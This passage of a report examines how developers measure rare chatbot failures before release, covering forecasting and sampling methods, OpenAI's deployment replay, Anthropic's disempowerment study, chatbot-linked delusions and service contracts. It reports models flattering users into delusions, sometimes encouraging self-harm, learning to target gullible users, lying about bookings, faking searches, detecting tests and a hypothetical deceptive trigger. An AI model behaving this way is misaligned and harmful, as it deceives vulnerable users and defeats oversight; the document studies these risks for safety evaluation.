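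### Learning from failures and planning for them

OpenAI relies heavily on what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and criticised this method in The Atlantic. He wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are getting bigger as systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

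Developers can reasonably rely on trial and error for failures that do little harm, can be reversed and happen often enough to study. ChatGPT's flattery was frequent enough to study, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A death can't be reversed, and if a failure happens once in a trillion interactions, the developer can't study it until it has already done harm. To prevent such failures, a developer has to predict them before release or make the system cautious in situations the developer hasn't yet seen.

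In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it, Anthropic asks it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best across the whole group. According to the constitution, some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, would use the answer to harm others. Claude should grant other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefits are large.

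Suppose a million people ask the same question, and a helpful answer is worth $1 to each of them. Claude should refuse if one of them would use the answer to do $10 million of harm, which is ten times the total benefit, but it should answer if the worst anyone could do was $100,000 of damage. The developer in the priced-share model would make the same calculation if it bore all of the harm.

For the dangerous question, the rule means refusing 999,999 customers to stop one. Most of that person's victims would probably have no connection to Anthropic, so customer demand alone would be unlikely to lead a company to adopt the rule, although fear of lawsuits or a scandal might. The rule also works only if the model detects the danger. It could lead Claude to refuse a request that might help someone make a weapon, but it wouldn't stop Claude from giving a wrong drug dose by mistake.

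## Whether rare failures can be measured before release

Developers can't advertise a failure rate that nobody has measured, and buyers and insurers can't write it into a contract. If someone could measure rare failures before release, customers could pay for a safer system without having experienced a failure themselves.

Ordinary tests are far too small to measure rare failures. If the hypothetical chatbot fails once in a million interactions, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures. A chatbot that failed ten times as often would still show no failures 99% of the time.

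Larger tests soon become expensive. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, takes about 10 million answers. By the same formula, a rate of one in a million takes 100 million answers, all of which would have to be graded. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn about rare failures from fewer answers.

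### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, learn more from a small test by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it causes a failure. A query that produces a good answer once could have an elicitation probability of 1% or one in a billion. Repeating the query many times helps to show which.

Suppose a developer wants to know how likely a chatbot is to answer a cooking question in rhyme. The method has six steps:

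1. Collect 1,000 cooking questions of the kind that users will ask.
2. Ask each question many times, and use the share of rhyming answers as an estimate of its elicitation probability, *p*.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p*. It is −1.93 when *p* is 0.1%, −1.53 when *p* is 1%, and 0.37 when *p* is 50%.
4. Take the ten highest scores and find the survival probability of each, *S*, which is the share of questions that score at least as high. It is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth highest.
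5. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, to these ten points. The slope *a* is negative because fewer questions reach the higher scores.
6. Extend the line to a larger number of questions, *n*. The highest score among *n* questions should be roughly the score that one question in *n* reaches, so *S* = 1/*n*.

The last step gives log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*. Since log(1/*n*) is −log *n*, the forecast score is ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. (The paper has a minus sign before *b*, apparently by mistake.) Reversing the third step turns the score back into a probability, *p* = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

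Suppose the tenth-highest elicitation probability in the test is 0.1%, the highest is 1%, and the line passes through both points. Then *a* is about −5.68 and *b* is about −15.58.

| Number of questions | Forecast score | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.31 | 26% |

No question in the test produced a rhyme more than 1% of the time. But the developer should expect users' first million questions to include one that produces a rhyme about a quarter of the time.

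The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the largest value follows a Gumbel distribution, and the tail of the data then forms a straight line on this scale. Elicitation probabilities are not guaranteed to behave this way, so Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of queries.

The researchers mainly tested requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also forecast worst-query risk, which is the highest probability that any single query in the larger set would elicit the information. Across tests of all sizes, 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten.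 The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very inaccurate.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead of concentrating on the highest scores. Underestimates are more dangerous because they give developers false confidence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that overestimates are also harmful, since they cause false alarms and can lead auditors to look in the wrong place.

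Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a developer can calculate from the model's word probabilities without generating answers, but real harmful answers can be worded in many ways. A smaller test used repeated sampling, and its forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

A bigger problem is that the line must be extended far beyond the range where it has been tested. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets of queries up to about a thousand times the size of the original test. A forecast from 1,000 queries to the hypothetical chatbot's 3 billion daily interactions would cover three million times as many. The researchers expect the trend to continue, but checking it at that scale would be prohibitively expensive.

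The trend may also depend on the choice of test queries. Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the trend may reflect differences among the prompts more than the model's range of answers. If so, two developers who collected their queries differently could get different forecasts for the same model.

The method can also miss a failure completely. The second of the two chatbots described at the start fails every time on one query in a million and never on the others. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly contain only queries with an elicitation probability of zero, so there would be no trend to extend. The forecast works only if the test includes queries that are similar to the most dangerous ones and have a lower but nonzero probability of eliciting the failure.

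### Making failures common enough to count

Another approach, known as importance sampling, is to alter the model so that it fails often, then correct for the alteration. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on harmful requests by adjusting a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. If the altered model is 10,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The results matched those of ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

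Angell and colleagues also showed that testing one answer per request can be misleading. When they took only the most predictable answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts at each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. A buyer who saw only the first result would have thought the two models equally safe.

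Later methods improve on earlier ones, but so far only on small models. Pernice and Aranguri picked out the requests that a small model would very occasionally fulfil, using up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in one set of tests, 95% of their estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average.

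All these methods estimate the chance of failure for a particular prompt, and small changes in wording can change that chance enormously. Angell and colleagues found one request that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully about once in seven million attempts. When they reworded it without trying to trick the model, the rate rose to about one in 700. A precise estimate for one wording therefore gives little assurance about others.

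The method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the developer of a closed model could use it but its customers could not.

### Estimating risk from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when 20 internal features are active at the same time, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure with any amount of ordinary testing.

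The assumption of independence greatly affects the estimate. If the same unusual situation activates all 20 features together, the probability could be as high as one in 100. The researchers therefore want to track how activity in each layer of the network affects the next, including how features vary together. They start with a description of the possible inputs and calculate the range of activity these produce in each layer in turn, from the first to the output.

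Early results were disappointing. In tests on very small language models, methods of this kind did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling (Wu and Hilton, 2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*).

Later work has had more success on a much simpler problem. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied small networks with random weights. Using about as much computing as 5,700 ordinary trials, their method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. The trials themselves would usually not produce the rare event even once.

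However, networks with random weights have not learned anything, and the researchers describe trained networks as a key open challenge. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which nobody has for the questions people ask a chatbot. It could eventually help with failures that testers can't trigger, but it can't yet give a buyer a failure rate for a commercial product.

### Replaying real conversations

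The best evidence about commercial models comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. They then had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next answer. Automated graders counted how often these answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the counts to predict how often each kind would occur after release.

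The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their predictions before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The predictions for two earlier models were retrospective.

Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. On the kinds that OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts also covered, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

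But for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates had barely changed. When rates did change, replay gave the better prediction for 8 of 11 kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the test system and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

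Even calculator hacking was about 350 times as common as a one-in-a-million failure. The researchers expected to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least about 0.003% of cases. A failure just below that threshold would happen almost 90,000 times a day in the hypothetical chatbot. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. They suggest replaying more of the riskiest conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, which could help if developers know which conversations are risky.

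### Tests that a model can recognise

Replay also reduces the risk that a model may behave differently because it detects a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of conventional test, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It judged about 5% of real conversations to be tests, and a similar share of replayed ones.

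In conventional tests for scheming and cheating, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being monitored or graded in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real conversations. If a model is more careful when it expects someone to check its work, a low failure rate in tests may not predict its behaviour with customers. These figures don't prove, however, that GPT-5.2 behaved better because it was being tested.

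Agents are harder to test by replay because their actions change files, databases and websites. Letting an unreleased agent work on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead used another model to simulate the results of the agent's actions. When this model had access to the original records and code, a third model could no longer distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. This is encouraging, but the sessions came from OpenAI's own programmers, whose work may differ from customers' work.

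### Failures with no precedent

Every forecast depends on future use resembling the data behind it, but people may start asking a chatbot for different things after a news event or when it gains a new tool. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's release than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting its system during these periods.

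Some failures may give no warning. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who replayed conversations from 2026 would find nothing wrong, however many they replayed. They could tell the model that it was 2032, but only if they thought of it, and the model might not believe them. This kind of failure is the main reason to keep working on estimates from a model's internals, despite the modest results so far.

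### What buyers would need to know

Buyers would learn little from a claim that a chatbot "fails once in a million interactions". *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability for a stated mix of tasks, so the same model can have different failure rates for a bank and a hospital. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes the probability of a failure from the number of failures over time and from their expected severity.

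A useful published figure would name the failure, describe the test questions and give a range for the rate, for example "between three and eight dangerous dosing errors per million questions about medicines". An independent tester should use the same questions and grading rules for every product. Developers should also publish how their earlier predictions compared with what happened after release, as OpenAI did for its replay study.

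Partial methods for measuring rare failures before release already exist. Kim and colleagues tested models on simple maths problems and found that, of two models with over 99.9% accuracy, one failed 2.4 times as often as the other. Failures were concentrated in a few versions of each problem. The version of one problem that used the fraction 2/7, for example, accounted for about 82% of one model's errors. By sampling the failure-prone versions more often and correcting for the extra sampling, the researchers needed up to 156 times fewer answers to estimate failure rates.

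Outsiders can also compare closed models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce extremely long answers to the same range of artificial prompts. The method needed only the models' answers and as few as 200 trials. It shows how models compare under standard conditions but not how often they will fail in use.

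For more realistic comparisons, Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data, and they identified the better of two models 64% of the time. That is better than guessing, but not reliable enough for a buyer to determine which of two similar products is safer.

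Directly comparing two chatbots might be affordable for a failure that testers can define clearly. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a chatbot that fails once in a million answers from one that fails twice in a million, a tester would need about 23 million answers from each. If producing and grading an answer cost one cent, the test would cost $230,000 per chatbot. If the automated grader wrongly flagged 0.1% of good answers, people would also have to check about 23,000 false alarms to find the better chatbot's 23 real failures.

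A large developer or insurer could pay to test 23 million answers, but a single customer would have little reason to, since every other buyer could use the published result for free. The tester would also have to repeat the work for each new model and each kind of failure. If a catastrophe must not happen even once in 11 trillion interactions, finding none in 23 million answers would provide almost no reassurance.

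## Who is harmed by rare failures

The hypothetical chatbot could average one failure in a million interactions and still fail much more often for a small group. For example, it could fail in one of every thousand interactions for 300,000 people, a thousandth of its users, and never for anyone else. At ten interactions a day, each person in that group would encounter a failure every 100 days on average, and about 97% would encounter at least one in a year.

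The table shows how the risk rises as the same 3,000 daily failures fall on fewer people. It assumes each user brings in $20 a year.

| Share of users at risk | People at risk | Failure rate for them | Average gap between failures | Yearly revenue from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 274 years | $6 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 3 million | 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 years | $60 million |
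| 1 in 1,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 days | $6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 days | $600,000 |

If each failure does $1,000 of harm to the person who receives the bad answer, the 300,000 people in the third row lose $3,650 each a year, or $1.095 billion in total. The developer earns $6 million a year from them, so even if they all left, its lost sales would equal about 0.5% of the harm. In the priced-share model, a developer with a share that small spends nothing on preventing these failures.

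In the earlier calculation, fully informed users would pay $1.08 billion for a safer chatbot however the failures were distributed. But that assumed they would keep using a chatbot even if it weren't made safer. People who can stop using it will pay no more for a safe version than the chatbot is worth to them.

If the users who encounter failures left, the chatbot would look better, because the remaining users would never encounter one. A safeguard that kept these users could still lose the developer money. If it annoyed the other users enough that 1% of them left, the developer would keep $6 million a year in sales from the users it protected but lose about $60 million from those who left.

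### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how such risks are distributed. The researchers examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025 for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

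One Claude model first removed conversations in which this was hardly possible, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

- Reality distortion potential is the risk that Claude gives the user false beliefs. A severe case is one in which Claude confirms a delusion or presents invented information as fact.
- Value judgement distortion potential arises when users let Claude decide what is right or wrong. It is severe if they do so systematically.
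- Action distortion potential arises when users hand over personal decisions or actions. It is severe if they hand over many of them, in several areas of life.

Anthropic puts the rate of severe potential for reality distortion at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, compared with about one in 2,100 for value judgement distortion and one in 6,000 for action distortion. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

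Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. These failures are hundreds of times as common as one in a million, but most people would still rarely or never have such a conversation.

In some of the severe cases, Claude agreed that everyday events proved that relatives or intelligence services were spying on the user. In others it agreed that the user was a prophet or a god. Typically the user proposed the idea, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer. Claude rarely made up the idea itself.

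The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health and wellness. In software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. This weakens the argument that large business customers will notice what individuals miss, because a company that buys Claude for its programmers could check every conversation and find almost none with this potential for distortion.

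The exact rates are uncertain. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. Moderate reality distortion potential occurred in about one conversation in 245, according to Anthropic's chart. If the model had wrongly rated a tenth of those conversations as severe, the count of severe cases would have risen by more than half.

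The ratings also measure potential harm, because the researchers couldn't see what people did afterwards. But in 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they showed signs of having acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, since many people would never return to report what happened.

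### Failures that users reward

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average. If users experience a failure as good service, their feedback encourages the developer to keep it.

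Users gave below-average ratings when they seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements, often because they regretted it. But people who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A developer that relied on complaints would therefore learn about actions users regretted, such as sending an embarrassing text message, sooner than about users' delusions.

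The people who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. But other research supports the same conclusion. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes a study in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50% more than other people did when judging the same situation. Users trusted these chatbots more and preferred them.

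Popular failures get worse only if the developer trains on the feedback. Anthropic tested this with a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. Developers use such models to reward chatbots during training. Claude wrote 32 answers to each of 360 prompts that invited it to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so training with it wouldn't have strongly encouraged the problem or removed it.

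Training directly on users' ratings could be more dangerous, because a model may learn to treat susceptible people differently. Suppose encouraging a user's bad idea raises the rating by one point with 2% of users and lowers it by one point with the other 98%. A model that encouraged everyone would lose an average of 0.96 points per user, while one that encouraged only the 2% would gain 0.02, which is better than encouraging nobody. Training that maximises ratings therefore favours singling out those users, however few they are, as long as the model can recognise them.

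In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. Only 2% of these users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them, and their descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving the rest appropriate advice. It did so even in versions of the test that didn't describe anyone as gullible.

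The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, so these tests missed the change. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

The researchers also used a second AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the chatbot booked travel and the booking system failed. The chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when trained without the filter, but with the filter it learned to talk them out of the trip instead, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

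The models in these experiments were small and the users were simulated, and real customers may be harder to sort into types. But later evidence supports two steps of the argument. The Claude ratings show that real people reward some harmful conversations, and OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 shows that a developer may release a model because users like it. Neither is evidence that a commercial model has learned to target susceptible customers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues note that ratings from paid reviewers carry less of this risk, because the model usually knows nothing about the reviewer.

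### Research on delusions

The most alarming reports are about people who develop delusions (fixed false beliefs) during long conversations with a chatbot. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and then turned to it for personal advice.

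Within eight weeks, one ChatGPT user came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed these beliefs. He contacted several politicians and was later admitted to a psychiatric ward. Seven months after leaving the ward, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. After messages in which either side expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long as they otherwise would have. A developer that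 measured success by time spent chatting would count those longer conversations as successes.

The users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in only 17% of cases. Answers that encourage or assist self-harm may be extremely rare among all the answers a chatbot gives, but they made up about one in ten of the answers to these users' suicidal messages.

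Warning people about flattery might not be enough to protect them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a perfectly rational user who knows that a chatbot may be flattering them. The user quickly notices extreme flattery and discounts it, but milder flattery can still lead them to a false belief.

Moore and colleagues studied only people who reported harm, so their figures can't show how common it is. Hospital records allow a rough estimate. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Of 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, 28 (about one in 7,700) had notes indicating that using a chatbot had worsened their psychosis.

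Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in a first psychotic episode. The researchers compared the 28 with 17 patients who also had a psychotic disorder but used AI for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes. Only 3 of those patients (18%) were in a first episode. People in the early stages of psychosis may therefore be especially vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with them.

A person may already have been unwell before a first psychotic episode. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had triggered new symptoms in a healthy person in only three. The difference between the groups could also come partly from the notes, because doctors have more reason to ask what led up to a first episode.

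Bergson and colleagues note that 24 of the 28 cases appeared in the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but they acknowledge that they can't establish causation. The period after the release covers more than half of the study, and many more people were using chatbots by then.

A Danish search of more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, as reported by PsyPost, produced a higher rate. According to Moore and colleagues, a chatbot may have played a harmful role for 38 of the patients. That is about one in 1,400, but it includes any kind of harm to mental health. Both searches could find only cases in which a patient mentioned a chatbot and someone wrote it down. They also missed everyone who never saw a psychiatrist. Bergson and colleagues think their figure agrees with OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, but that estimate measures distress, not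 harm from ChatGPT.

### Worse answers for some users

A chatbot can also be slightly worse for one group in everything it does. If it answers 95% of questions correctly for most people but 85% for a group that makes up 2% of users, that group gets wrong answers three times as often, while overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 94.8%.

In 2024 Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara at MIT gave three leading models the same factual questions with different descriptions of the person asking. The answers tended to be worse for users described as having weaker English, having less education or living outside the United States. People with little education may also find it harder to spot a wrong answer, so those who receive the most errors may complain least. Developers have since replaced these models, so the size of the gap may have changed.

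In a more recent study, psychiatrists wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make to ChatGPT and 79 ordinary ones for comparison. All the versions they tested often responded inappropriately to the psychotic statements, and the free version was the most likely to affirm them, according to The Washington Times (2026). The psychiatrists were particularly concerned about poorer users, who they think are also at greater risk of psychosis.

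This is what we would expect if developers offered their safest products to paying customers. It may also be a side effect of giving free users a cheaper model, without any decision about safety. The gap could close as models improve. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional claims.

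### Whether chatbots cause the harm

Chatbot use and mental health crises will often coincide by chance, because both are common. In surveys of several populations, roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for mental health, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites 22% for Americans aged 18 to 21, the age at which psychosis most often begins.

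Suppose that one young adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year. Ten million young adults would then have 2,000 first episodes. If 22% of these young adults used chatbots for mental health advice, 440 of the episodes would occur among those users even if chatbots caused none of them. Some of these 440 people would discuss their delusions with the chatbot, and their chat logs could look much like the ones Moore and colleagues studied.

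Illness can also lead to heavy chatbot use. A person who is becoming manic may sleep little and have a lot to say, and a chatbot is available all night. Karthik Sarma, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, calls the question of which comes first a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

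Individual cases often have several possible causes. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose psychosis they attribute to drugs. The chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, so it may have made a dangerous situation worse without starting it. Østergaard's patient is stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed, because he had no history of illness and had taken no drugs. But a first manic episode in a man in his twenties is not unusual, and one case can't show what would have happened without ChatGPT.

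Some vulnerable people benefit from chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. But that chatbot was built for therapy, and Sharma and colleagues cite two other trials of chatbot use that found no lasting benefit to well-being.

A chatbot could help most people in distress and badly harm a few of them. A trial with 200 participants would show the average benefit but would have an 82% chance of missing a harm that affects one person in a thousand. Making the chatbot refuse all conversations about mental health might prevent that harm but also take useful support away from the other 999.

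To test whether a chatbot's behaviour causes delusions, researchers would need to compare similar people who use chatbots for similar reasons but receive different versions. Developers create such groups whenever they release a new model to some randomly chosen users before others. With users' consent, researchers could record their psychiatric history, drug use and early symptoms, then give half of them a version that agrees less readily. They should then count first psychotic episodes in the users' medical records, as well as any improvements in mental health. People who don't use chatbots would be a poorer comparison group because they may differ from users in age, loneliness and many other respects.

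If the usual rate is one first episode per 5,000 people a year, and the more agreeable version raises it by half, a study would need to follow about 400,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No hospital could recruit that many, but a developer with 300 million users could. The study could be smaller if it enrolled people at high risk or counted milder symptoms.

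Outside researchers have only begun to gain access to the necessary data. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three research groups design their own studies of Claude, each covering roughly 250,000 conversations. To protect privacy, the researchers saw only summary categories and percentages, so they couldn't have followed individual users to find out who became ill. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford are studying patients' chat logs, which could show whether delusions appeared before or after heavy use began.

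Developers have reasons both to support and to oppose a larger study. Proof of harm would help people who are suing them, while a finding of no harm would protect them only if the public trusted whoever ran the study.

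## Whether contracts and insurance price rare failures

If businesses value protection from rare failures, their contracts and insurance should reflect it. A bank that worries about harmful answers on its help line could ask the developer to pay for each one, or it could insure itself against the cost. Contracts are stronger evidence of what customers want than executives' remarks, because a supplier that breaks a contract has to pay.

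### What developers promise

A service-level agreement is a contract term in which a supplier promises a measured level of service and a remedy if it falls short. The usual measure for online software is uptime, the share of the month during which the service is available. In a 30-day month, a promise of 99.9% uptime allows about 43 minutes of downtime, 99.5% allows 3.6 hours and 99% allows 7.2 hours.

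Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* promises 99.5% uptime to businesses that use its Gemini models. Downtime counts only if more than 5% of valid requests produce a server error for at least five minutes in a row, so a service that failed to answer 4% of requests all month would have 100% uptime under the agreement.

If Google misses the target, the customer can claim a credit against future bills. The credit is 10% of the month's charge if uptime was at least 99%, 25% if it was between 95% and 99%, and 50% if it was lower. The customer has to claim within 30 days and supply log files that show the problem. The agreement allows no other remedy for a missed target.

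Suppose the bank from the earlier examples pays one cent for each of its ten million monthly interactions, or $100,000 a month. A ten-hour outage would cut uptime to 98.6% and entitle the bank to a $25,000 credit. The bank would get no credit for the ten harmful answers it can expect each month, or even for a month in which every answer was wrong, as long as the service delivered the answers without a server error.

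Most suppliers leave this limit implicit, but commercetools' *Standard Service Level Agreement for AI Agents* states it explicitly. The company, which sells software for online shops, promises that its agents will be available 99% of the time and says that availability "does not cover output correctness, task success, or latency" (delay). It also excludes problems caused by other companies' language models, including inaccurate answers. If such a model gives a shopper the wrong price, the shop can't claim a credit from commercetools. The model's developer probably won't pay either, because developers disclaim accuracy in their own contracts.

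| Service | Uptime | Downtime allowed in 30 days | Speed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Fast mode | 99.9% | 43 minutes | For GPT-5.6 and earlier models |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | 99.9% | 43 minutes | On some paid tiers |
| Google, Gemini models | 99.5% | 3.6 hours | For three models, with reserved capacity |
| Anthropic, Priority Tier (no longer sold) | 99.5% (a target) | 3.6 hours | None |
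| commercetools, AI agents | 99% | 7.2 hours | None |
| Anthropic, standard tier | Best effort | No limit | None |

The Microsoft uptime figure comes from *The Azure OpenAI SLA and support plans*, a guide for buyers by the consultancy Redress Compliance. It lists Microsoft's credits as 10% of the monthly charge when uptime falls below 99.9% and 25% when it falls below 99%, and confirms that answer quality is not covered. To claim a credit, customers must report when the outage happened, how many users it affected and where they were, and what errors occurred (Microsoft, 2025).

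Even for outages, credits are small compared with the damage. If the bank loses $50,000 for every hour its help line is down, a six-hour outage costs it $300,000. Microsoft's credit on a $100,000 bill would be $10,000, about 3% of the loss.

### What the higher tiers sell

Developers also sell premium services, which show what some businesses will pay extra for. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a service that gives faster answers than standard processing at a higher price. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, Fast mode costs $16 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the customer sends and $80 per million that the model writes. Most older models come with a promised minimum speed, such as 80 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the GPT-6 models have none. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, large customers may receive credits if the company misses a speed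 target.

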